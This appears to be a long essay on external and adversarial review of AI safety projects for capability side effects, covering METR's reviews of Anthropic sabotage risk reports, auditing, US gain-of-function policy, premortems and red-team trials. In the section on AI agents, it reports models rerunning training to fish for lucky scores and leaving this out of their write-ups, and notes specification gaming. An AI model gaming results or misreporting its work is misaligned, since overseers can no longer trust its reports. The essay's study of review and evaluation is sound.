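METR has had more access to Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might take harmful actions on their own. It did much the same for a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was generally represented clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. A reviewer with the full text can also judge whether the passages cut from the public version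 would change a reader's conclusions.

The company can revise its report in response to such a review, which is useful but can hide what was wrong with the first draft. METR dealt with this by publishing two reviews, one of the 11 February version and one of a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March, with an appendix describing how the two reviews differ (METR, 2026).

METR doesn't always agree with the assessments it reviews. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, since METR was judging the argument for it. This was the updated review, which took into account changes that METR (2026) expected Anthropic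 to make. METR published in May, about three months after the report's date, and a safety team waiting to start work might not accept such a delay.

Giving reviewers more access increases the risk of a leak. If each of six reviewers has a 1 percent chance of leaking something, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent. If the team plans to publish the project anyway, it mostly loses a few months of lead time. But when the team means to withhold a method because it would speed up capabilities, a leak could cause the harm that the review was supposed to prevent.

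One way to limit this is to show each reviewer only what the job requires. Dr Ruiz, the calibration team's judge, can test the two trained models without seeing the recipe that produced them. A second reviewer could read the recipe at the team's office, under a confidentiality agreement, and leave without a copy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest similar arrangements for auditing AI companies, in which only some auditors see the most sensitive material.

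### Who picks and pays

Reviewers have a reason to please the researchers who hire them. Even if everyone is honest, researchers who can choose among several reviewers may settle on the one who usually approves.

Norway uses outside reviewers to counter self-assessment bias in its public works. Since 2000, outside consultants have checked the cost estimates of large state projects before parliament sets the budget, and since 2005 they have also reviewed the choice of project at an earlier stage. The finance ministry decides which firms may do this work. The consultants do their own analysis of the cost risks, and parliament usually sets a budget with an 85 percent chance of being enough. Samset and Volden (2013), in *Investing for Impact*, found that about 80 percent of 40 completed projects had stayed within their budgets.

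That is close to the target for a sample of 40, and much better than in Flyvbjerg's international data, where 86 percent of projects overran. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Flyvbjerg's projects had budgets based on a single forecast, while the Norwegian budgets include a reserve. Without similar Norwegian projects that nobody reviewed, we can't tell how much of the result is due to independent reviewers and how much to bigger budgets.

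Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for the developers of the most advanced AI systems, with independent auditors who get access to private information, check the companies' safety claims, and publish their conclusions. The lowest of the proposal's four levels of assurance corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

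To protect auditors' independence, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the demand for audits, but their point about companies assessing themselves is still sound.

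This kind of audit could still miss a safety project's capability externality. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, model and data security, and broader social harms such as addiction to AI. A safety method that makes the next model better at reasoning doesn't clearly belong under any of these. However, the auditors would look at how a company makes safety decisions, and they could ask to see its self-assessments and what happened afterwards.

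The power to commission an outside review helps only if someone uses it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can request an external review of its risk reports. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. A rule that sends every tenth project to outside review would not depend on anyone deciding to request it.

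For grants, the simplest arrangement is for the funder to pay reviewers a fixed fee and assign them from a pool, so that applicants can't choose them. Funders are biased too, since they want to fund good projects and may not welcome news that one is risky. But they have less at stake in any single proposal than the applicants do.

### Biologists lose the final say

American biology has gone further than AI in taking this judgement away from researchers. In May 2025 a presidential order directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a germ or toxin more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, began suspending projects. NIH's *Implementation Update* (18 June 2025) also gave scientists until 30 June to search their own work for projects the agency had missed.

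NIH staff and leadership then disagreed about who could shorten the list. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the agency's infectious disease institute identified the projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they thought didn't. The principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH called the removals inappropriate because the final decisions were to come later under a new policy.

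The list of suspensions included about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It cited a Washington Post report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. Many of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system. The group argued that the scientists were studying existing resistance in order to overcome it. The group has an obvious interest in the funding, but its examples are specific enough for other biologists to check.

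Both sides were partly right. Nobody can check staff's judgement if they can quietly remove projects before anyone has agreed on a test. But a broad list does a lot of damage when everything on it loses its funding. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a second look the following week, but these projects lost their funding in mid-2025, and in late July 2026 NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said flagged research was still on hold.

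Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a project goes through several checks.

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and attests to the answer in writing. The institution certifies it.
2. If the answer is "possibly", the scientist and a review group at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. The group has at least five members, none with a conflict of interest.
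3. The funding agency reads the attestations for every proposal it might fund, including those that say "no", and looks for missed cases.
4. If the agency wants to fund a possible case, the scientist and the review group write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single national board reviews both and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

The scientist still makes the first judgement and helps write the document that the national board will read. If neither the scientist nor the institution thinks of a risk, it may never reach the board. The policy's main protection against this is that the board may audit a random selection of up to 25 percent of the "no" answers each year.

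Unlike Rappert's counts of flagged manuscripts, that audit could provide an estimate of how many cases people miss. Suppose scientists submit 2,000 "no" answers, and the board checks 500 and finds 5 that should have been "possibly". Then there are probably about 20 such errors in total, including 15 still undetected. A lab could do the same with safety projects whose researchers rated the risk negligible. But the American board doesn't have to audit anything, since 25 percent is only an upper limit.

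The penalties also give scientists a reason to answer "possibly" where they once had a reason to answer "no". A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal funding for up to five years, while one who reports a harmless project faces paperwork and delay. If AI funders adopted similar penalties, self-assessments might start to overstate the risk, and applying an uplift factor calculated from older assessments would increase the error.

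### Objections to the new rules

Critics of the policy mostly object to its wording. The seven prohibited outcomes include altering which species or tissues a germ can infect, but the policy counts them only if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". Research has the potential for such an outcome if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". One expert might take "non-trivial" to mean 1 percent and another 20 percent. The word "negligible" in a safety team's self-assessment is open to similar disagreement.

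Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, thinks agencies could implement the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks its purpose is to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Both comments are in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, supports strong oversight but says the categories of research are so broad that shutting them down would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work.

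The earlier American rules relied more on lists of particular germs. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new rules start from the possible consequences of the research. A list is easy to apply but misses anything that isn't on it, while a rule about consequences can cover new dangers but leads to more arguments about what it covers. AI funders would face the same choice between listing risky methods, such as new training techniques, and asking about any project that might raise capabilities.

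Official guidance could settle many of these arguments, but the policy gives two different deadlines for it, 120 days and 180 days. Counted from the policy's date of 20 July, these fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. NIH said it would work to the earlier deadline but doesn't appear to have published its guidance by early December. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), from August, concerns a separate draft biosafety policy that would replace its rules on genetic engineering in laboratories. Until the guidance is out and the national board exists, the flagged projects stay on hold, and nobody can say whether the new system catches more dangerous research than the old one.

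AI safety researchers won't have to follow these rules. The policy exempts purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions.

### Advice or a veto

Reviewers' powers range from commenting on a project to stopping it. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS advise the people who decide on papers. Stanford's panel could hold up a grant until the researchers had responded. The American biology board makes recommendations to the agencies, which still award the money. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, describes two bills from March 2025 that would go further by creating a board to approve federal funding for high-risk biology.

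The main argument for giving outside reviewers a veto is that researchers can ignore advice. The argument against it is that reviewers make mistakes, and they will probably be blamed more for approving a harmful project than for blocking a useful one.

The harm from reviewers' mistakes depends on how many reviewers have to agree. Suppose 50 of 1,000 safety projects would cause a material capability externality, and six reviewers read every project. Each reviewer objects to 60 percent of the harmful projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

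| A project stops if | Harmful projects stopped, of 50 | Harmless projects stopped, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| any reviewer objects | 50 | 445 |
| at least three object | 41 | 15 |
| all six object | 2 | 0 |

Giving each reviewer a veto would stop nearly half of the harmless projects. Requiring three objections does much better, but that result depends on the reviewers making independent errors. If they share a blind spot, they will tend to miss the same harmful projects.

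A single objection could instead lead to a closer look. If one reviewer suspects that the calibration training will improve reasoning, the team can run a small version of its paired test before the funder releases the rest of the money. The test takes a few weeks and lets the team measure the effect instead of arguing about it, but it can't settle worries about how other people will use the method later.

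### How often reviewers agree

If two competent panels often reach opposite verdicts on the same project, each verdict depends heavily on who happened to be on the panel. NeurIPS measured this in 2021 by sending some papers to two committees that didn't know about each other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 percent of the papers, as mentioned earlier, and would have disagreed on 35 percent if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

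Some of these papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted close calls as agreement, the disagreement fell to 16 percent. But for 24 of the 882 papers, each committee was unanimous, yet the two reached opposite decisions, so a panel's unanimity should give a funder little reassurance.

Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is closer to judging dual-use risk. The committees agreed much less on these flags. One set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers.

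Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If every flag was justified and every problem was equally easy to notice, the number of papers with a problem would be about

23 × 22 / 3 ≈ 169,

and each set of committees would have found only 13 or 14 percent of them. The estimate is very rough, because it depends on an overlap of three papers. False alarms would make it too high, and problems that almost nobody notices would make it too low. Either way, a conference that relied on one committee would have missed most of the papers that another committee thought worth a second look.

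Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about which papers to flag, and clearer instructions might help. "Is there at least a 10 percent chance that this method raises accuracy by 1 point on these three benchmarks?" should produce more agreement than "Does this raise ethical concerns?" Rare cases would still be hard to agree on. When the committees picked the very best papers for special presentation, one chose 29 and the other 25, and they again agreed on only 3. A funder that wants reviewers to pick out the few most dangerous projects should expect similar disagreement.

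AI models would be convenient reviewers because they are cheap, they can read a hundred proposals overnight, and a lab can run its own model without sending anything outside. But the lab should first check whether the model can judge risk well. It could collect 100 pairs of safety proposals, have experts choose the riskier one in each pair, and count how often the model makes the same choice.

Coin tosses would usually match the experts on 40 to 60 of the 100 pairs, so a model that matched them on 60 might be little better than chance. A lab could still use such a model to list possible side effects for a person to consider, since only some of the suggestions need to be good, but it shouldn't let the model decide which projects go ahead.

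The same test would work for human reviewers. If three reviewers each matched the experts on 75 percent of the pairs and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would match the experts about 84 percent of the time. But the experts' choices are only opinions about research proposals, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a reviewer can predict a capability externality.

### Reviewers who think like the authors

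Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors and σ² is the variance of one reviewer's error, then the average of *n* reviewers has

variance = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

With ρ = 0, this is the earlier rule, and six reviewers cut the variance to a sixth. With ρ = 0.5, six reviewers cut it only to 58 percent, about what 1.7 independent reviewers would achieve, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below half.

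Safety researchers can easily develop shared assumptions because they read the same papers and attend the same workshops, and many have worked at the same few companies. If the field believes that interpretability never improves leading models, or that a rival would publish any useful method within months anyway, a panel of safety researchers will probably not challenge an assessment that relies on either belief. Researchers also tend to think well of their own field, as the Swedish survey showed. Shared interests are another problem, as in Themsen's Danish case.

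People from outside the field ask different questions. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case included people from a university, an AI governance programme and the nonprofit SaferAI, and it borrowed its methods from older safety-critical industries. The reviewers used a scheme that car makers apply to hazards to assess how severe the harm could be, how exposed people were to it and how well anyone could control it. They then asked whether the evidence was strong enough for a danger of that size, a comparison DeepMind's paper didn't include.

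The most useful outside reviewer for capability externalities may be someone who trains large models for a living. They will know whether a cleaner set of training data or a cheaper way of grading answers would be valuable, and may see uses that safety researchers would not think of. However, they can also use the idea in their own work. A confidentiality agreement forbids copying the method, but the reviewer will still remember which approach worked.

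A university researcher who used to work at a leading lab would be a safer choice than a current employee of a rival, although their knowledge would be somewhat out of date. For projects inside a company, an engineer from another team can read everything without the secret getting out, but this wouldn't count as external review because the engineer works for the company that would benefit from the gain. The company could rely on the engineer for technical facts and leave the judgement to someone else. A team told to find a harmful use has a different role from either of these reviewers, because its members would be failing at their job if they simply agreed with the authors.

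Reviewers should read the plan and write down their own probability before they open the calibration team's self-assessment. If they see the team's 15 percent first, many will probably write something between 10 and 20, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. Each reviewer should do this reading and writing alone before the panel meets, as the DeepMind reviewers did with their first list of concerns.

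Separate estimates can also show how accurate the reviewers are. When Dr Ruiz publishes the test results, the team and every reviewer each get a Brier score for the same outcome. One project proves very little, but a funder that kept these scores for a few years could see whether outsiders predict capability gains better than authors do, and which kinds of outsider do best. If outsiders are no better, the funder can spend the money for outside review on more tests.

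## Asking a second team to find the harmful use

In an adversarial assessment, a funder tells a second team to find the harmful use, or to refute the argument that there is none, and pays the team more if it succeeds. An ordinary reviewer, by contrast, can read the calibration team's plan carefully, find nothing wrong with it, and still have done the job properly. For a capability externality, the second team has to show that the safety method does help make models more capable.

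The bonus is there because a search for side effects has no clear stopping point. Authors who want to continue their work have a reason to stop searching once they have a plausible argument that the project is safe, and a reviewer on a fixed fee has little reason to search much longer than they would.

### Setting up the attack

The calibration team gave a 10 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, someone else would publish a version of its method that raises accuracy by at least 1 percentage point. Attackers can test this early by trying to build such a version themselves. With invented figures, the procedure might go like this:

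1. The authors write a claim that an attacker could prove wrong: "Two engineers with our paper, our code and $20,000 of computing power cannot, within four weeks, build a version of our method that raises accuracy by 1 percentage point over a matched control."
2. The funder fixes that budget, then chooses and pays the attackers, so the authors can't pick people who will go easy on them.
3. The attackers are engineers who have made models more capable before. A second team of safety researchers might overlook the same uses as the authors.
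4. Dr Ruiz, the judge, sets the success criterion before anyone starts. She chooses the benchmarks and the number of training runs, and she keeps back a set of questions that the attackers never see.
5. The attackers submit one version and explain why they think it works. The authors reply in writing.
6. Dr Ruiz retrains the submitted version and its control, scores both on the hidden questions, and rules on the claim.

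Good engineers can improve almost any model in four weeks, so the control should include every change the attackers made except the calibration method. Otherwise, if the attackers also cleaned up the training data, the authors could fairly reply that the cleaner data produced the gain.

Few projects justify four weeks of engineering. A funder could instead ask for a premortem, in which people imagine that the harm has already happened and explain why, or for a structured attack, in which they list the ways each step of the authors' argument could fail. Both take much less work than a practical trial, but they produce ideas rather than measurements.

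### Imagining that the harm has happened

Gary Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007) describes the premortem as a way to make it safe for people with doubts to speak up during planning. The leader explains the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager. Afterwards, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

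The announcement for the calibration team could be that it is December 2028 and a leading company has used the method to train a much more capable model. Someone might write that a model with reliable confidence can pick out its own best answers, and that these would make good training data for the next model. The team's planned test would not detect that use because it compares the accuracy of two finished models.

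The evidence for premortems is thin. Klein's article cites one study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in 1989, as showing that people who imagine an event has already occurred are 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study counted reasons and didn't assess their quality, so someone who lists thirteen reasons instead of ten may have added three silly ones.

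Collins describes two later experiments that tested the premortem. Veinott and colleagues gave 178 students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. Gallop and Bischoff had 101 experienced managers and engineers look for risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The premortem teams found more risks than the brainstorming teams, counting only risks that a panel of experts rated both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that the real project had missed.

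The torpedo study is the most relevant, because it measured the quality of the ideas and the panel didn't know which technique each team had used. But its sample was small, since 101 people in teams of four to six make only about 20 teams, or around ten for each technique.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found that the exercise lowered students' confidence in a plan, this time for dealing with a computer security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups did no better than people working alone. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already overconfident, and confidence ratings alone can't show whether they were.

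*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the least encouraging results. Across four studies, 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Doing a premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one also put more of the blame for their imagined failures on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather, and they did no more than others to improve their results.

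A safety team could easily do the same. "A careless company misused our work" is a plausible reason for the harm, but it gives the team nothing to change. The instructions could require at least one reason within the team's control, although nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan. They therefore ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. A safety project may need the same discretion, but without a record nobody can check later whether the group foresaw the harm. Dr Ruiz could keep the only copy of such a record.

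### Pretend critics and sincere ones

Evidence suggests that devil's advocates, who attack a claim because it is their job, are less useful than people who really disagree. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the position they argued for, one known not to, and one whose real opinion was unknown. People came up with more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three.

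The difference doesn't seem to come from better arguments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. The other people's arguments were preprogrammed, so a dissenter who wanted a larger award gave identical arguments whether participants believed he meant them or thought the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. In an earlier study that Nemeth and colleagues mention, devil's advocates mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. An interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* suggests this is because you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

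These experiments measured how a critic affects other people's thinking. That matters for a written critique, which works only if the authors take it seriously. To find a sincere critic, a funder could ask candidates how likely they think a capability gain is, and hire the one who says 40 percent over the one who says 5. It shouldn't then treat the 40 percent as an unbiased forecast, because it chose the person for giving a high estimate. Sincerity matters much less in a practical trial, where a measured gain of 2 points counts whatever the engineer believed beforehand.

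### Going through the argument step by step

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invite outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws in a safety case. It calls each doubt about the argument a defeater, and provides a checklist of defeaters for the claim that a model can't help with cyberattacks. With a checklist, reviewers don't have to rediscover the common mistakes each time.

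Capability externalities need a checklist of their own. For the calibration project, it might start with these doubts.

| Step in the authors' argument | How it could fail | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The training changes only the model's stated confidence | The answers change too | Compare the two models' answers one by one |
| The three benchmarks would reveal any general gain | The gain is in planning or coding, which they don't cover | Add tests that the judge chooses |
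| Reliable confidence is no use for making models more capable | Developers use it to select training data | Ask an engineer who selects training data |
| A rival would publish the same method within six months | No rival is working on it | Ask the authors to name the rival |
| The team will remove the worked solutions before it releases its data | The release date arrives first | Inspect the data before release |

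The release plan could fail because of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own plans will take even when they know similar ones ran late. So attackers should give more credit to a safeguard the team has already built than to one it only intends to build.

Small doubts add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95 percent confident in the whole fragment, they needed to be 99.3 percent confident in each part, since

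0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

if the parts are independent. If attackers were 95 percent confident in each of the five steps in the table, they could be only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent confident that all five hold. This doesn't put the risk of a capability gain at 23 percent, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. An argument also does better if it has more than one route to the same place. With two independent routes that are each 80 percent reliable, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent.

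Attackers with a fixed budget have to decide which doubts to pursue. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers weigh how likely a doubt is to hold up, how much damage it would do to the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. A simple version is

priority = chance the doubt holds × loss of confidence if it does / hours needed.

A doubt that has a 20 percent chance of being correct, would lower confidence by 80 points and would take 40 hours to investigate scores 0.4 (0.2 × 80 ÷ 40). One that has a 50 percent chance of being correct, would lower confidence by 10 points and would take 5 hours scores 1 (0.5 × 10 ÷ 5), so the attackers should investigate the second doubt first.

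### Trying to get the gain

A practical trial can settle an argument that would otherwise go on indefinitely, but it can go wrong in both directions.

Attackers who try many versions will sometimes find a gain that isn't there. Suppose they test 20 useless versions on 1,000 questions, and each version has a 10 percent chance of appearing to gain a point through luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version appears to succeed is

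1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

This is why Dr Ruiz retrains the submitted version and scores it on hidden questions. If she uses 10,000 of them, a version that did well only by luck will almost certainly fail.

A trial can also miss a gain that is there. Two engineers working full time for four weeks put in about 320 hours. If finding the capability use takes engineers like them 2,000 hours on average, and they are equally likely to find it in any hour, their chance of success is

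1 − *e*^(−320/2,000) ≈ 15 percent.

So 85 percent of such trials would miss the harmful use. Once the paper is published, hundreds of engineers may start looking.

Nobody knows in advance that the real figure is 2,000 hours, but a funder can find out how good its attackers are. It could give them ten older safety methods that turned out to raise capabilities, mixed with some that didn't, without telling them which are which. If they find the gain in only two of the ten, their failure to find one in a new method is weak evidence that it has none. The old methods would have to be obscure, because engineers already know what preference training led to.

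### Whether AI agents could do it cheaply

Agents can work through the night and try hundreds of versions, so a funder might hope to run a trial on every project. Epoch AI has run something close to the check on attackers just described, although it was studying how well AI can automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. People had recently found one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

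On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time the part that followed the rules achieved only 15 percent. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. The agents had thousands of dollars of computing power and still missed most of SDPO's improvement. If the same agents searched a safety method for a capability gain and found none, that would be weak evidence that none existed.

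An attacker's task is easier in one respect, because the attacker already has the safety method. But the agents struggled even when they had the answer. Epoch AI tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of them matched the original result. One of the newer models, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. An agent might wrongly dismiss a useful method in the same way.

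An agent's claim to have succeeded isn't reliable either. Both of the original models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything carefully, which uses up much of the saving.

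Agents did no better on open research questions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Among other weaknesses, the agents judged poorly what was worth publishing and had trouble abandoning an approach that wasn't working.

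AI agents do much better when there is a number to improve. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. One such task is to train a small image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 is best both at this task and at specification gaming, which means getting a good score in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

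In a capability trial, someone has to think of a use for the calibration method, which is an open question, and then someone has to try many versions and measure the accuracy of each. For now, people should do the first part and agents can do much of the second. This advice may soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The record of a failed attack by an agent should therefore include the date, and the funder should repeat the attack with newer models.

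### Asking a model for the odds

AI models could also assign probabilities to the steps of an argument. Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. This process is easy to repeat with models, but it helps only if they don't all share the same bias.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for such a lean in 16 models. In 60 scenarios, they asked each model for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. They classed 14 models as optimistic and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as pessimistic, using the formula

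skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

where a positive score is supposed to mean optimism. But the formula just adds the two answers and subtracts 100. A model that gives success 60 percent and failure 60 percent scores +20, and so does a gloomier one that gives 40 and 80. A model that says 90 and 10 scores zero, however unrealistic its hopes. The study is good evidence that models' probabilities often don't add up, which is a reason to ask for both. It is weak evidence that models would underrate a capability externality.

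Its other experiments are more helpful to someone writing the question. When the scenario stated a base rate, every model repeated it. A warning about optimism bias lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by only 3.6 points. Adding a sentence of favourable background instead of an unfavourable one moved the estimates by about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet. An author who describes the project to the model can therefore change the answer a lot without saying anything false, so the judge should write the description.

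### What the attack can cost

A successful trial produces a method for making models more capable, and that method may be new. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models have a similar problem, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that work on those tests could cause unintended harm. The problem is worse if a lab runs the trial itself, because it then owns the improved method. The lab could promise in advance not to use the method, but outsiders couldn't check whether it kept that promise.

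Running the trial at a university on small models reduces this danger, but it also makes a failed attack less informative, since some methods help only large models. A funder should skip the trial if the result wouldn't change its decision. If the premortem has already produced a convincing capability use, the funder can ask the authors to change the method without paying anyone to demonstrate that use. If the worry is direct misuse, the attackers should only argue in writing, among a few people, because a working demonstration could itself cause the harm.

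Attackers who earn a bonus for success may also exaggerate. Suppose they gain $5,000 if Dr Ruiz confirms their result and lose $1,000 of their fee if she doesn't. If *q* is the chance that she confirms it, submitting pays whenever

5,000*q* > 1,000(1 − *q*),

which means whenever *q* is above 1 in 6. Raising the penalty to $5,000 would move the threshold to 1 in 2 and save Dr Ruiz some work, but it would also discourage attackers from reporting honest suspicions. A low penalty makes sense when a retest is cheap. Written attacks are harder to police because there is nothing to retest, so the funder could pay only for doubts that the authors concede or the judge upholds.

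### When to stop, and what to do with the result

The attackers should agree to some limits before they start:

- They stop as soon as one version meets the criterion, and don't go on to find out whether 1 point could become 5.
- They stop when the budget runs out, even if they feel close. A funder that extends every promising search will end up developing the method.
- They stop and tell Dr Ruiz immediately if a score jumps by more than an agreed amount, such as 3 points. Shevlane and colleagues likewise recommend that developers pause a training run when tests give sufficiently worrying results.
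- They keep a log of every training run, including the failures, so that nobody can present the luckiest of 20 as the only one.

If the attack succeeds, the recipe should stay with the attackers, the authors and Dr Ruiz. Other engineers who learn only that the claim failed will still know there is something to look for, so the funder may want to delay announcing the failure until the authors have decided whether to publish their method. If the authors change the method to remove the gain, the attackers should get another try with new benchmarks. Otherwise the authors might remove only the part of the gain that the old benchmarks measured.

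If the attack fails, the report should describe the search as well as its outcome, because "No capability externality found" could follow an afternoon of searching or a year of it. A more useful finding would be "Two engineers spent 320 hours on a small open model in early 2027, tried 20 versions and found no gain of 1 point or more", which the funder can weigh against the base rate and the reviewers' estimates.

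## Deciding what to do with the corrected estimate

In the 60-project example, a new project whose researchers call the risk negligible starts with a 20 percent chance of a material capability externality. A clean review or a failed attack should lower that figure by an amount that depends on how often reviewers and attackers are right. A funder can estimate how often they are right by testing them on old projects with known outcomes.

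Suppose reviewers flag 70 percent of the projects that have a material externality and 20 percent of the others. The adversarial team succeeds on 50 percent of the projects that have one and 5 percent of the others. (These figures are also invented.) Each result changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result with an externality / chance of the result without one).

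For a project that passes both checks, the calculation has three steps:

1. A 20 percent risk is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
2. The reviewers don't flag the project. That happens to 30 percent of projects with an externality and 80 percent of the others, so the odds become 0.25 × 0.30/0.80 ≈ 0.094, a risk of about 9 percent.
3. The attack fails, which happens to 50 percent and 95 percent. The odds become 0.094 × 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.049, a risk of about 5 percent.

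If the reviewers had flagged the project, the odds after step 2 would have been 0.25 × 0.70/0.20 = 0.875, a risk of about 47 percent. The table shows every combination for 1,000 projects.

| Reviewers | Attack | Projects with a material externality | Other projects | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | Fails | 30 | 608 | 5% |
| No flag | Succeeds | 30 | 32 | 48% |
| Flag | Fails | 70 | 152 | 32% |
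| Flag | Succeeds | 70 | 8 | 90% |

After a failed attack, a flagged project's estimated risk is 32 percent, which is still higher than before anyone checked. The failed attack therefore hasn't cleared the project, though its team may claim it has.

The 5 percent figure assumes that reviewers and attackers make independent mistakes, which is rarely true. Both tend to catch the obvious cases and miss the obscure ones. Suppose the attackers still succeed on half of all projects with an externality, but on only 20 percent of those the reviewers missed. The risk after two clean results is then 48 out of 656, or about 7 percent. If the attackers never catch anything the reviewers missed, the second check doesn't lower the risk, which stays at about 9 percent.

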